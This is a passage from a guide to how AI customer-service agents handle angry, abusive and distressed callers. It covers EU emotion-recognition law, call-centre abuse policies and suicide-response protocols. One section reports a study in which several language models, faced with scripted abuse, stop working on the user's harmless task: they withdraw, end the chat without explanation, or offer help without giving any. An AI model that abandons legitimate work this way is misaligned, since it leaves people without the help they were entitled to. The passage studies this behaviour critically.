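- A caller with slurred or slow speech after a stroke can sound drunk or depressed. Somebody who stammers may pause for so long that the AI agent talks over them.
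- Callers who are hard of hearing may speak loudly and ask for the same thing three times, which on most acoustic measures resembles anger.
- Some autistic people speak with a flat or unusual intonation. A detector could take that for sadness or hostility, and it could also miss a real emergency because the caller describes it calmly.
- People raise their voices, and their pitch, to be heard over noise. A patient caller at a bus stop can come out sounding like a furious one in a kitchen.

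Small differences in accuracy between groups of callers can concentrate the errors on a few people. Suppose that, in the illustrative 100,000 calls, the system handles the speech of 5% of callers badly, so that its specificity for them is 90% instead of 98%. They would account for 499 false flags, about a fifth of the total. The follow-up question should clear most of these, but a system that misread the first sentence may well misread the answer. If it gets half of this group's answers wrong, about 250 of their false flags remain, compared with 95 from everyone else. The group then accounts for almost three-quarters of the remaining false flags, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 63% to about 33%.

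A second check of whether a caller is upset can repeat the first check's error. An operator can make the second check more independent by changing the channel, for instance by texting the question or offering two buttons in the chat. It can also limit the harm from mistakes. A caller whom the AI agent wrongly believes to be upset loses little if the agent only slows down and offers help. If the agent instead warns them about their behaviour, the operator may be penalising someone for an accent or a disability, which is unkind and, in many countries, a legal problem.

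### Swearing is poor evidence of abuse

A list of banned words is an easy way to detect swearing because it needs no training data and no threshold. However, it will also flag harmless names that contain a swear word, such as Cockburn and Scunthorpe, and miss threats made without swearing, such as a caller saying quietly that he knows where the staff park their cars.

The June 2026 poll by the vendor Parloa suggests that many people who swear at these systems are trying to reach a person. Tangermann reports that 17% use profanity, but doesn't make clear whether that is 17% of all 1,001 respondents, which would be about 170 people, or only of those who had tried to get round a chatbot (more than half), which could be as few as 85 people, or under 9% of the sample.

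On either reading, the poll counts people, so it doesn't measure what share of calls contain swearing or how much of that swearing is abusive. The top complaint, which 25.9% of respondents ranked first, was talking to a bot that doesn't understand them, and that is a reason to swear that has nothing to do with hurting anybody.

Abusive callers probably swear more than other callers do, but swearing is weak evidence of abuse because plenty of frustrated people swear too, and there are far more of them. The target of the words is a better guide. "Where's my bloody parcel?" is about the parcel. "Get me a bloody human" is a request for a handoff, and the AI agent should treat it as one. "You stupid cow" is an insult aimed at whoever answers, so it meets the definition of abuse. A language model, unlike a word list, can usually tell these apart from the text. It also helps to check whether the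 swearing stops once the caller has been offered a person.

### What EU law requires of systems that infer emotions

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes a caller's voice but not typed words. The law firm CMS's summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, gives systems that infer emotions from written text as an example of what the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work doesn't cover. A system that analyses a transcript of a phone call is probably treated the same way, provided that it doesn't also use the sound of the voice.

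The European Commission's May 2026 draft uses call centres as an example. A system that evaluates tone, pitch and volume to decide when to route an angry customer to a person is emotion recognition, and therefore high-risk. Calling the output an "angry attitude" doesn't avoid the rules. The draft allows for detecting a raised voice or a whisper, as long as the system doesn't infer an emotion from it. The table applies these distinctions to customer service.

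| What the system does | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Infers anger from a typed chat | No |
| Detects a whisper and turns up the caller's volume | Probably not |
| Sends callers who sound angry to an adviser | Yes |
| Scores recorded calls afterwards for customers' mood | Yes |
| Infers from the voice that a caller intends to deceive | Probably, because the definition includes intentions |
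| Tracks an adviser's mood during a call | Yes, and generally banned |

Speech-to-speech models are harder to classify because they process the caller's voice regardless of what the operator wants from it. The definition depends on whether the system's purpose is to recognise emotion. An operator has probably given the model that purpose if it tells the model to judge callers' feelings from tone and pitch, the instruction that made audio useful in the clinical study.

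Since 2 August 2026, operators have had to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and given no later than the first exposure, so on a phone line it belongs in the greeting. The duty covers analysis after the event as well as live analysis (European Commission, 2026). Operators must also disclose their purposes under data protection law, though not under the AI Act. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. Fines for breaching the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

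Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt. A company that wants to screen callers' voices for fraud without telling them shouldn't rely on this exemption, because the European Commission ties it to the rules that govern the powers of law enforcement authorities, which do not include retailers.

The heavier duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An operator that buys a voice-based detector today therefore has a year before they apply. Because the voice added so little in the clinical study, most operators would do better to rely on the words and a good follow-up question, at least until they have shown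 that a detector works on their own calls.

Advisers have stronger protection than callers. The Act has banned inferring workers' emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a list from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes call centres that use voice recognition to track employees' emotions such as anger. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* confirms that the ban doesn't cover customers' emotions. A handoff puts both people on the same line, so an operator that analyses callers' voices has to exclude the adviser's voice or stop the analysis when the adviser joins.

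## Responding to angry and abusive callers

Call centres and public complaints offices already have rules for handling abusive callers, and most operators of AI agents will start from those. An adviser lets the caller be angry about the problem, says which behaviour has to stop, gives a warning, ends the call if the behaviour continues, records what happened and leaves the caller another way to get in touch. Some of these steps help to solve the caller's problem, which an AI agent still has to do. Others protect the adviser, and it is much less clear that an AI agent needs that protection.

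### The rules for advisers

*A Policy for Dealing with Abusive Customers*, from the trade website Call Centre Helper, also distinguishes anger from abuse by who or what the words are aimed at, and it counts "You're not bloody listening to me" as abuse. This test works less well for software. The AI agent in Mei Patel's call talked over her twice, so the same words from her would have been an accurate complaint.

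The NSW Ombudsman handles complaints about public services in New South Wales. Its manual, *Managing unreasonable conduct by a complainant* (2021), recommends a sequence called CARP for angry callers: control the interaction and one's own temper, acknowledge the anger, refocus on the issue, then solve the problem. The order matters because an adviser who offers a solution too early will have to explain it several times to a caller who still wants to tell their story. The manual also advises against letting people vent for more than five minutes, because longer venting can revive the bad feelings. An AI agent has no temper to control, and it can look up the account while the caller is talking and have an answer ready when they pause.

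If the anger turns into abuse, the manual tells staff to name the behaviour, ask the person to change it, state the consequence, offer a choice if possible and carry the consequence out. COTA Queensland's *Dealing with Difficult Calls* (2026) follows nearly the same order, and suggests that the caller ring back when they can talk without abuse. Call Centre Helper's *When Is It OK to Hang-Up on a Customer?* tells advisers never to say "calm down", because it irritates people further. Callers traditionally get two warnings before an adviser hangs up, though a manager it quotes allowed only one. His staff had to explain why they were hanging up but didn't have to wait for a reply.

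Public bodies give more detail about what happens after the call. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about government departments and the National Health Service. Its *Respectful behaviour policy* (2025) has three stages, called ask, warn and manage. The NSW Ombudsman's *Managing Unreasonable Conduct by Complainants policy* (2025) lets managers limit whom a person can contact, about what, when and how.

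| | Call Centre Helper | NSW Ombudsman | PHSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ending a call | Two warnings | A request, then a warning | A request that explains the consequence |
| Next step | A manager rings back, usually the next day | A written warning | A warning that lasts six months |
| If it happens again | A specialist adviser, then email only | Limits for up to 12 months, with a review every three | Restrictions for six months after the last incident |
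| Complete cut-off | After a fourth offence | Last resort, with the Ombudsman's approval | Severe cases, with senior approval |

The biggest difference is in the last row. A shop's customers can go elsewhere, but someone with a complaint about a public service has no other ombudsman to go to. The NSW Ombudsman therefore has managers consider whether the complaint has merit, and whether homelessness, illness, a language barrier or a personal crisis contributed to the behaviour. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Unreasonable complainant conduct quick guide* (2023) also reminds staff that bad conduct doesn't make a complaint invalid. An online clothes shop could use the call centre model with little harm. A water company, or the bank that holds a customer's mortgage, is much closer to the ombudsman's position.

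Operators shouldn't paste any of these policies into an AI agent's instructions without editing them. PHSO's examples of unacceptable behaviour include rudeness, and demanding to speak to senior colleagues in the hope of a different answer. Experienced staff will apply that list with some tact, but a language model might apply it literally and warn a caller for asking for a supervisor, which callers in Spain have a right to do.

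### Harm to advisers, and what is left without it

The evidence that abuse harms advisers is reasonable, though much of it is correlational. The review *Exploring the psychological health of emergency dispatch centre operatives* includes a study of 48 staff who said that about 7% of their calls were verbally abusive. Those who reported more abusive calls also reported more emotional exhaustion, anxiety and depersonalisation (a detached attitude towards the people they serve), but not more depression. Causation could run partly the other way, since an exhausted call handler may perceive more calls as abusive.

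Advisers probably feel this strain partly because they have to sound friendly while someone insults them. *Inbound Call Centers and Emotional Dissonance in the Job Demands* uses the term emotional dissonance for the gap between the feelings workers have to display and the ones they have. Some people mind this less than others. Call Centre Helper's *How to Protect Your Agents From Customer Abuse* quotes a former adviser who enjoyed abusive calls so much that colleagues passed theirs on to him.

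Verbal abuse is much more common than violence. In a 2022 survey by Japan's trade union confederation, 55% of people who had suffered harassment in the previous three years reported verbal abuse and 7% reported physical violence, according to *Impacts of workplace verbal aggression classified via text mining*. That paper also cites research linking workplace bullying to greater distress among colleagues who were not targets. *Emotional Labour and Work-Family Conflict in Voice-to-Voice and Face-to-Face Customer Relations* reports that 11% of workers in Europe experienced verbal abuse in the previous month, but that figure includes abuse from bosses and colleagues.

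Most of this harm disappears when software handles the call alone, but supervisors may hear the recording later and an adviser may take over the call. An operator can protect these staff without cutting the caller off, for instance by giving supervisors a transcript instead of the audio and warning the adviser before the handoff.

Another reason for the rules is that difficult people use up resources. Organisations told the NSW Ombudsman that unreasonable conduct arises in about 3–5% of cases but can take 25–30% of their resources. At the midpoints of those ranges, such a case takes about nine times the resources of an ordinary one. These figures are staff impressions, and they cover people who write excessive numbers of letters as well as people who shout. An AI agent can take many calls at once, so a caller who rants at it for ten minutes uses some computing and adds to the operator's phone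 charges but rarely makes anybody else wait.

There seem to be two reasons for an AI agent to end an abusive call. If a caller only shouts, the agent can't find out what they need, and at some point staying on the line helps neither side. Callers may also get used to insulting whoever answers and continue when a human adviser picks up. This second effect is plausible but unproven, and callers might instead vent their anger at the AI agent and be calmer with the adviser.

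### How callers react to different replies

*Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (Wallis, 2023) argues that people swear at a phone system when it does something odd and doesn't explain it. In ordinary conversation, someone who answers a question with silence or an irrelevant remark is expected to explain, and other people punish them if they don't. Wallis applies this idea to transcripts of people making travel plans with experimental phone systems, working backwards from the swear words to find what went wrong. He examines only two conversations closely, so this is more of a hypothesis than a finding. Still, the fix it suggests takes little effort. Mei Patel's AI agent, for example, could have told her it was placing the exchange for her jigsaw before it went silent for five seconds.

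*A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) is the best-known comparison of replies to abuse, though it predates current language models. The researchers wrote 109 typical abusive remarks, based on real conversations, and tried them on systems such as Alexa and Siri, along with older and experimental chatbots. They collected 2,441 replies and asked 472 people how appropriate each would be at work. Polite refusal scored highest, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving no answer scored 0.45, telling the user off 0.42, and flirting and insulting the user back 0.34 each.

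The ranking is fairly consistent at the top and bottom, but the differences between types of reply are small compared with the variation in ratings within each type. Jokes did well with raters aged 25 to 34 but came last among those aged 45 and over, so an AI agent that can't tell how old a caller is should avoid them. The remarks were nearly all sexual, and a polite refusal meant declining to answer them rather than declining to help with something like a bill. The raters were also onlookers, and Cercas Curry and Rieser did not test whether any reply stops the abuse, which they named as the next thing to study. Not answering ranked second, but it would be a poor choice on the phone, where silence sounds like a technical fault.

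A human-like AI agent could also make angry customers angrier. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues gave 197 people a story about a broken camera. Some read a neutral version, and others read one with delays and unhelpful phone calls, written to make them angry. All of them then used a simple chatbot, which appeared either as "the Automated Customer Service Center" or as "Jamie", with a face and sentences in the first person. Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain version 2.58. Participants who read the neutral story gave Jamie slightly more than the plain version, but that difference could be due to chance.

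Disappointed expectations seem to explain the effect. In a later experiment, people expected more of Jamie than of the plain version beforehand, but rated the two about the same afterwards. The effect went away when the chatbot clearly answered the customer's questions, although the statistical evidence for that contrast is weak. When the chatbot warned people in advance not to expect too much, they no longer expected more of Jamie than of the plain version.

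Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 chats with a telecoms company's cartoon assistant from 2016 and 2017. Among angry customers, those who used the assistant's name were less satisfied. That result is borderline, and some angry people may have used the name sarcastically. The experiments are limited too, because participants only imagined being angry and used menus on a chatbot far less capable than current AI agents.

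Operators should not make their AI agents as mechanical as possible, because the same agent has to answer both grieving and angry callers. In a parallel experiment with a sad story, participants preferred Jamie, the more humanlike agent, by 2.53 stars to 1.90. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021), a summary by the same team, suggests playing down what the chatbot can do, as the messaging company Slack did with a bot that apologised for being just a bot. For someone who has lost money, a joke is probably less helpful than a plain statement of what the agent can do, such as "I can check your payments and refund a duplicate".

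### How eight models responded to repeated abuse

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what current models do when a user with a harmless request becomes abusive. Each conversation has five user messages. The first is a neutral request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing, and the next four move through frustration, an insult, personal abuse and sustained abuse, while the task stays the same. The team wrote eight such sequences, each in English and Chinese, and ran each version three times, for 48 conversations per model. In another eight conversations per model, the user stayed frustrated but did not use insults. Across eight models, the test produced 448 conversations and 2,240 replies.

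Three other language models then labelled every reply. Hard disengagement means stating that help is over without offering a way to resume it. Soft withdrawal means stepping back without going that far, for example by pausing until the user is ready. The models also labelled whether each reply offered further help, whether it did any work on a task, and whether it set a boundary by responding to the user's tone. The table shows the results for the fifth reply, after sustained abuse.

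| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Did task-related work | Set a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
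| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |

The two Claude models' results are the most worrying for customer service. The models never shut the user out and offered further help in every reply, but only about one in six replies did any of the work. A caller who is told "I'm here whenever you're ready to continue" still doesn't have the refund. An operator that counted only refusals or dropped calls would give both models a perfect score.

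Grok 4.5 still found something useful to do at the fifth message in 44 of 48 conversations, which suggests that the other models, given the same opening requests, usually could have too. The judges couldn't check whether any work was left, because they saw only one message and one reply at a time. A model that had already fixed the code might reasonably just reply to the insult.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half the conversations, typically with a short line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." None of its final replies mentioned the user's behaviour. A call centre would mark an adviser down for that, because the caller doesn't learn why the call ended. The experiment recorded only text. On a phone line, a model that says it is leaving but has no tool for hanging up would leave the caller connected to an AI agent that has stopped helping.

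There were no hard endings in the first three replies, four in the fourth and 62 in the fifth, out of 384 each time. Most therefore came at the third abusive message, much as they would with an adviser following a three-strike rule. Frustration without insults led to only one hard ending in 64 conversations. The overall rates in English and Chinese were almost the same.

The label for hard disengagement is fairly reliable, with an F1 score of 0.84 when compared with human coders. F1 penalises both missed cases and false ones, and is 1 when the labels match perfectly. The label for soft withdrawal scored only 0.64 to 0.68, so differences of a few points in that column mean little. With 48 conversations, a result of 0% is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

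The bigger limitation is that Guey and colleagues gave the models no operator instructions and used scripted abuse instead of live customers. A company's AI agent would have a policy, tools and access to the caller's account, and one sentence telling it to keep working through insults might change these figures completely. Operators therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often such an agent will abandon callers. The results do show that an operator can't assume a model will keep working, or that its next version will behave like the last. An operator that moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol without adjusting its instructions could go from a model that did some work in 79% of final replies to one that did so in 25%.

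### Keep working, set a boundary or end the call

One option is for the AI agent to ignore the insults and continue with the caller's request. No human adviser is hurt, the caller gets the help they rang for, and nobody has to decide whether an unclear word was an insult. This also suits the many people who swear only to reach a person. However, Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a UNESCO report's concern that submissive replies from assistants with female voices reinforce the idea of women as subservient. That concern was mainly about assistants that flirted or played along, which an AI agent reading out a refund date does not do, but an operator that gives its AI agent a woman's voice should still take it seriously.

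Alternatively, the AI agent can ask the caller to stop the abuse while it continues working on their problem. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 each set a boundary in 75% of their final replies and did task-related work in most of them, so an agent can do both. The wording needs care. The NSW Ombudsman's scripts include telling the caller that the adviser is uncomfortable with the swearing, which a person can say honestly but software probably can't. A condition such as "I can only continue if you stop" is also risky, because if the abuse continues, the AI agent has to either abandon a valid complaint or show that it didn't mean what it said. The agent can avoid both problems by saying, "Please leave out the insults. I'm still working on your refund."

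The third possibility is for the AI agent to end the call after warnings, as a human adviser would. Callers then face the same standard whoever answers, and some may call back calmer. According to Call Centre Helper's policy guide, the contact centre manager at the vacuum cleaner company Vax rings abusive customers the next day, which gives them a chance to apologise, and the company finds that the abuse often came from troubles unrelated to the contact centre. But at Vax the hang-up is only one part of a procedure in which a manager also listens to the recording and somebody rings the customer back. An operator that copies only the hang-up keeps the step that protected staff without the steps that made the procedure fair to customers, and leaves the caller with the wrong bill and a second grievance.

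On balance, the AI agent should let a first insult pass, set a plain boundary if the insults continue, and keep working on the problem as long as progress is possible. It should end a call because progress has stopped, not to punish the caller, and it should always tell the caller how to get back in touch. Keeping an abusive caller on the line seems to do little harm compared with dropping a valid complaint. A trial showing that callers return calmer after a hang-up and get their problems solved sooner would be a reason to change this approach, but no one has run one yet.

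One argument for ending abusive conversations applies even when no staff are involved. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end chats in its consumer products, mainly as exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI systems. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but that tests of Claude Opus 4 found a consistent aversion to harm and apparent distress with users who persisted in seeking harmful content. If the model might be able to suffer, letting it leave is a precaution that places little burden on users. The safeguards are sensible, since ending a chat is a last resort, the model should not do it when someone may be at imminent risk, and the user can start a new chat at once. The burden is greater in customer service, where a household may have only one water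 supplier and starting again can mean another queue and another identity check. An operator that takes the welfare argument seriously could instead pass the unfinished task, without the insults, to a fresh session or to an adviser, so that the model can leave and the customer still gets an answer.

### Threats, sexual harassment and blocked lines

A threat against staff or a building matters even if only software heard it, because somebody could still get hurt. The NSW Ombudsman's manual tells staff to repeat the caller's words as exactly as they can and ask whether the caller meant them, so that the caller confirms the threat or takes it back. For an AI agent, this also catches speech recognition errors. Staff then take notes, explain the consequences, which may include calling the police, and try to return to the original problem. They don't hang up if someone may need to trace the call.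 With a bomb threat, they keep the caller talking and ask when and where.

PHSO is stricter and will probably stop all direct contact without warning after a single threat, and report the person to the police. That protects staff, but an AI agent doesn't need to get away from the caller, and it may learn more the longer it listens. It does need a tool that alerts a supervisor during the call, because otherwise nobody will know about the threat until they read the transcript. The agent can ignore "I'll have you switched off", which doesn't threaten any person. A threat of suicide is a crisis and needs a completely different response.

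Sexual harassment is one of the few cases in which call centres let advisers hang up without warning. AI agents will receive it often. About 5% of the 600,000 conversations from which Cercas Curry and Rieser drew their examples contained abuse, most of it sexually explicit. If the caller also has a real request, the AI agent can briefly reject the remark and return to the request. If there is no request, it can ask once whether the caller needs help with their account and then end the call. It shouldn't joke or play along, and it shouldn't transfer the caller to an adviser without warning the adviser first.

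Some callers don't abuse anybody but tie up the line with pranks, silence or dozens of calls a day. Call Centre Helper suggests sending known pranksters to a very long queue, perhaps for an hour. That is a bad idea for any service that people may need urgently, because phone numbers change hands and households share them. Limiting simultaneous calls from one number does less damage. The AI agent can also tell a silent caller how to get back in touch and end the call after two or three unanswered prompts, though some silent callers can't speak safely.

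Repeated calls about the same unsolved problem should be handled differently, by solving the problem. A person should make any decision to restrict a caller, give reasons and set an end date, as both ombudsmen do. PHSO also considers at its first stage whether the caller needs an adjustment for a disability. For instance, a caller with Tourette syndrome may swear involuntarily, and an automatic flag on their account would penalise them on every future call.

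### An overcharged caller, turn by turn

Suppose a broadband company has charged Tom Reid £42 twice. He has passed the identity check, and the AI agent can view payments, refund duplicates, open complaints, send texts and transfer calls.

Suppose a caller begins, "You've taken my money twice and I've been on this bloody phone for half an hour." A bad reply is "I understand your frustration, but please refrain from offensive language." It reprimands him when he hasn't insulted anyone, and he still doesn't know whether the AI agent understood the problem. A better reply is "Half an hour is a long wait, and I'm sorry. I'm looking at your payments now, which takes a few seconds." This acknowledges his anger and explains the silence that follows.

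Suppose a caller breaks a silence with "Are you thick? I told the last one all this." The AI agent should tell him what it has found: "I can see two payments of £42, on 3 and 4 November. The second is our mistake. Shall I refund it to the card you used?" It should not ask him to explain again or threaten to end the call over one insult. Nor should it comment on the insult, because an answer is more likely than a reprimand to stop the abuse.

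Reid's reply, "Yes, obviously, you useless idiot," contains the clear yes that the AI agent needs before it can act, but a model that reacts only to the insult will miss it. Answering "I'm happy to help when you're ready to speak respectfully" would be polite but unhelpful, a pattern Guey and colleagues often found. Instead, the AI agent should issue the refund, check that the tool has confirmed it, and then say, "I've refunded the £42. It should reach your card within five working days. I'll keep helping, but please leave out the insults." The agent reports the refund before mentioning the insults, so Reid can't take the refund as a reward for good behaviour.

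Suppose a caller who was charged twice is told that his card refund will take five days. He says he'll be overdrawn by Friday and calls the AI agent a moron. It would be a mistake for the agent to promise compensation that the policy doesn't allow, or to say the conversation is over. A good reply deals with the overdraft: "I can't make the card refund any faster. If the double charge costs you a bank fee, our complaints team can look at paying it back. I can open that complaint now, or put you through to a person, which is about a six-minute wait. Which would you like?"

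Reid answers with more insults, and does so again when the AI agent repeats the question. The AI agent can open the complaint anyway, since this has no downside for him, and text him the details. It then warns him that it will end the call, because neither apologising for another ten minutes nor hanging up mid-sentence would help him: "Your £42 refund is on its way, and I've opened a complaint about any bank fees. I've texted you both reference numbers. I can't do more without an answer from you, so I'm going to end the call. If you'd like a person now, say so and I'll connect you. You can also reply to the text or ring back at any time." It waits a few seconds before hanging up, in case he asks for the transfer.

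## Helping callers in distress or danger

Tom Reid was angry about £42, and getting it back solved most of his problem. Other callers are too upset to follow what the AI agent tells them, or are coping with an illness or a death that makes the usual process unworkable. A few are in danger. The table separates these three levels because a response that suits one level can be useless or insulting at another.

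| Level | Example | What the AI agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Upset about the matter | "My card's been declined and I've got the kids in the car." | Slow down, say less and fix the problem |
| Vulnerable | "My husband died in October and I can't face all these forms." | Adapt the service and record only what it needs |
| Possibly in immediate danger | "I don't want to be here any more." | Ask directly, bring in a person and stay on the line |

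People can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The AI agent must therefore be able to change its response during a call.

### How often callers are at risk of suicide

The best figures on suicidal customers come from debt collection. *Vulnerability* (Fitch, Evans and Trend, 2017) reports a survey of 1,573 collections staff at 27 UK organisations. One in four frontline staff had spoken in the past year to at least one customer they seriously believed might kill themselves. The 1,226 frontline staff had 657 such conversations, excluding remarks they took as a turn of phrase. *Banks' role in suicide prevention* (Bond, 2026) gives one in three for the same research, possibly because that figure includes remarks made in the heat of the moment.

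An adviser can easily go a year without such a call, but an AI agent that took over the calls of 500 of these advisers would hear from about 270 people at serious risk each year, or five a week, if callers were as open with it. Debt lines are an extreme case. Bond, who works at the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, cites a survey of adults in England in which 21% of people with problem debt had ever attempted suicide, compared with 7% of those without. A clothes shop will get far fewer of these calls but should still expect some.

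The advisers who take over may not be ready either. In the 2016 survey, a quarter of frontline staff were unsure what to do on such a call, and 37% thought they had too little training. Some companies have since paid for courses. Samaritans, a charity that runs a listening line in the UK and Ireland, trained call staff at Barclays after the bank noticed more customers saying they wanted to end their lives. Samaritans says the energy supplier OVO also uses the charity's training.

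### Callers who are upset about the problem

Most callers in distress are upset by the problem they called about, and solving it helps them more than sympathy does. A father whose card stops working at a petrol station wants it to work again, and one sentence of acknowledgement is enough. Giving him a crisis line number would be worse than saying nothing, because it implies that the AI agent thinks he is unstable.

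The AI agent should change how it talks to callers in distress. Fitch and colleagues warn that customers in shock may take in only small amounts of information, and suggest a written summary and a second conversation later. The UK Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff* (2023) recommends using simpler, shorter wording and asking customers to repeat back what they have understood. An AI agent should therefore ask one question at a time and send a text message at the end. "I've stopped the old card, so nobody can use it. Where should I send the new one?" is easier to follow than a description of the whole replacement process.

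Operators should also make voice agents wait longer before replying when a caller seems upset. The software treats a short pause as a sign that the caller has finished, but someone who is crying pauses in the middle of sentences, so the agent may talk over them. The longer wait should not be used on every call because it would make the agent feel sluggish to other callers. If the system mistakes a calm caller for an upset one, that caller waits a few extra seconds.

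### Vulnerable callers

Customers mention illness much more often than suicide. In an average month, each frontline collector surveyed by Fitch and colleagues heard about 15 customers with a serious illness. But Bond reports that 58% of vulnerable customers told none of their financial providers about their circumstances. Of those who did tell a provider, 58% said the provider made changes as a result.

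British debt collectors commonly use a protocol called TEXAS for these disclosures. The adviser thanks the customer, explains how the company will use the information, gets explicit consent to record it, asks how the situation affects them, and tells them where else they can get help. An AI agent can do most of this in a few sentences: "Thank you for telling me. I can put a note on your account that you'd rather have letters than calls, so you won't have to explain again. Our account staff would see it. Shall I?" If the caller says no, the AI agent should still adapt the rest of the call. The Government Debt Management Function points out that TEXAS assumes consent is the company's legal basis for keeping health information, so an operator using another basis will need different wording.

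The note should record what the caller needs, and usually not why. "Large print, afternoon calls only" is useful to anyone who opens the account, but most of them don't need to know the diagnosis. AI agents add a problem because the operator often keeps a recording and a full transcript. A discreet note does little to protect the caller's privacy if 50 employees can search the transcript for "cancer". The operator has to restrict access to these records and delete them on a schedule, or the consent question is misleading.

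The AI agent shouldn't guess what a vulnerable caller wants. Fitch and colleagues describe a customer of the lender Vanquis who wrote to say that he had terminal lung cancer and was losing his sight. Some customers in that position want the debt written off, while others want to keep paying and have some control over their money, so staff asked him what he wanted. They also offered large-print statements and gave him a few weeks to decide. When he later wrote that he couldn't pay, they stopped pursuing the debt. An AI agent could have asked the question and arranged the large print, but a person should decide whether to write off the debt.

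Sometimes a worried relative rings instead of the customer. The AI agent can't discuss the account with a relative who has no authority over it, but it can listen. The Government Debt Management Function advises staff to record such concerns as unverified and to explain that the company will share them with the customer. This explanation matters because the relative may not want the customer to know about the call.

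### What to do when a caller may be in immediate danger

Fitch and colleagues wrote a protocol for suicidal customers called BLAKE: breathe, listen, ask, keep the customer safe, and end with a summary. HSE's *Responding to a person in suicidal distress* (2024), guidance from the Irish health service for any staff who deal with the public, covers similar ground and adds details to collect, such as the person's location and phone number. Software doesn't need to breathe, but most of the rest can carry over in roughly this order:

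1. **Stop the account business, including any identity check.** "I'm sorry things are this bad. The bill can wait."
2. **Ask directly.** "Are you thinking about suicide?"
3. **Alert an adviser as soon as the caller says yes or gives no clear answer.** The conversation continues while the adviser gets ready.
4. **Find out how immediate the danger is.** "Are you safe right now? Where are you? Is anyone with you?" The AI agent also checks which number to ring if the line drops.
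5. **Give one crisis number that works where the caller is.** If the caller's life is in immediate danger, give the emergency number instead.
6. **Stay until the adviser has joined and the caller has answered them.**
7. **Make sure that somebody deals with the original problem later.**

Fitch and colleagues tell staff to contact the emergency services if a customer is harming themselves, has just done so or is about to. The same applies if the customer can't respond, clearly intends to die or has a plan. *Threatening suicide* also warns staff at the financial firm Just that a caller who suddenly becomes calm after great distress may have decided to end their life. An AI agent that mistakes this calm for improvement could become less vigilant when the caller is in most danger.

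Callers can also be in physical danger. A caller who has chest pains or smells gas needs the right emergency number at once, and asking about their feelings first would delay it.

### Does asking about suicide do harm?

The evidence so far is reassuring about the common fear that asking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head. DeCou and Schumann, in *On the iatrogenic risk of assessing suicidality*, pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They still want more good trials before ruling out harm. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* followed people through repeated questioning. The questions didn't appear to make suicidal thoughts worse overall,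 but a small number of people gave negative feedback.

Being asked the question by a lender's software during a call about arrears is different from answering it in a study, so this research doesn't settle the matter for AI agents. But not asking also carries a risk. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes an automated system that judged from people's written answers how much help they needed. The system was particularly likely to miss suicidal thoughts until the researchers added an explicit question about them.

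The guidance for staff conflicts on who should ask callers about suicide. HSE says anyone who deals with the public should ask clearly and directly if something makes them wonder about it. Fitch and colleagues would let only experienced specialists raise the subject with a customer who hasn't disclosed anything. HSE's rule is better for an AI agent when the caller's own words raise the possibility, because a specialist may be many minutes away. If the only sign is a flat voice, it is enough to ask, "How are you coping with all this?"

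When the AI agent asks about suicide, it should use the word "suicide". Fitch and colleagues warn that vaguer questions, such as whether the customer wants it all to end, produce answers that nobody can interpret. A plain question also clears up figures of speech. One collector in their survey asked whether a customer was serious about suicide, and the customer explained that they had only been trying to express how they felt about their finances.

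### How AI systems respond to suicidal users

The chatbots of a few years ago responded badly to users at risk of suicide. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* summarises a 2025 study of 29 apps that advertised mental health support. The researchers sent each app a series of increasingly alarming messages, based on a standard clinical scale of suicide risk. No app responded adequately. More than half were marginally sufficient, and the rest were inadequate. Most gave emergency numbers for the United States, and only just over half gave the right number even after the researchers told them where the user was.

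Today's models do much of this well, with some gaps. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set weighted criteria for a good reply to each conversation. The median model met 71% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88%, compared with 99% for reference replies that the clinicians had approved. Models very rarely moralised or wrote anything harmful, but they were weaker at calming the situation down (median 46%) and pointing to practical help (median 70%).

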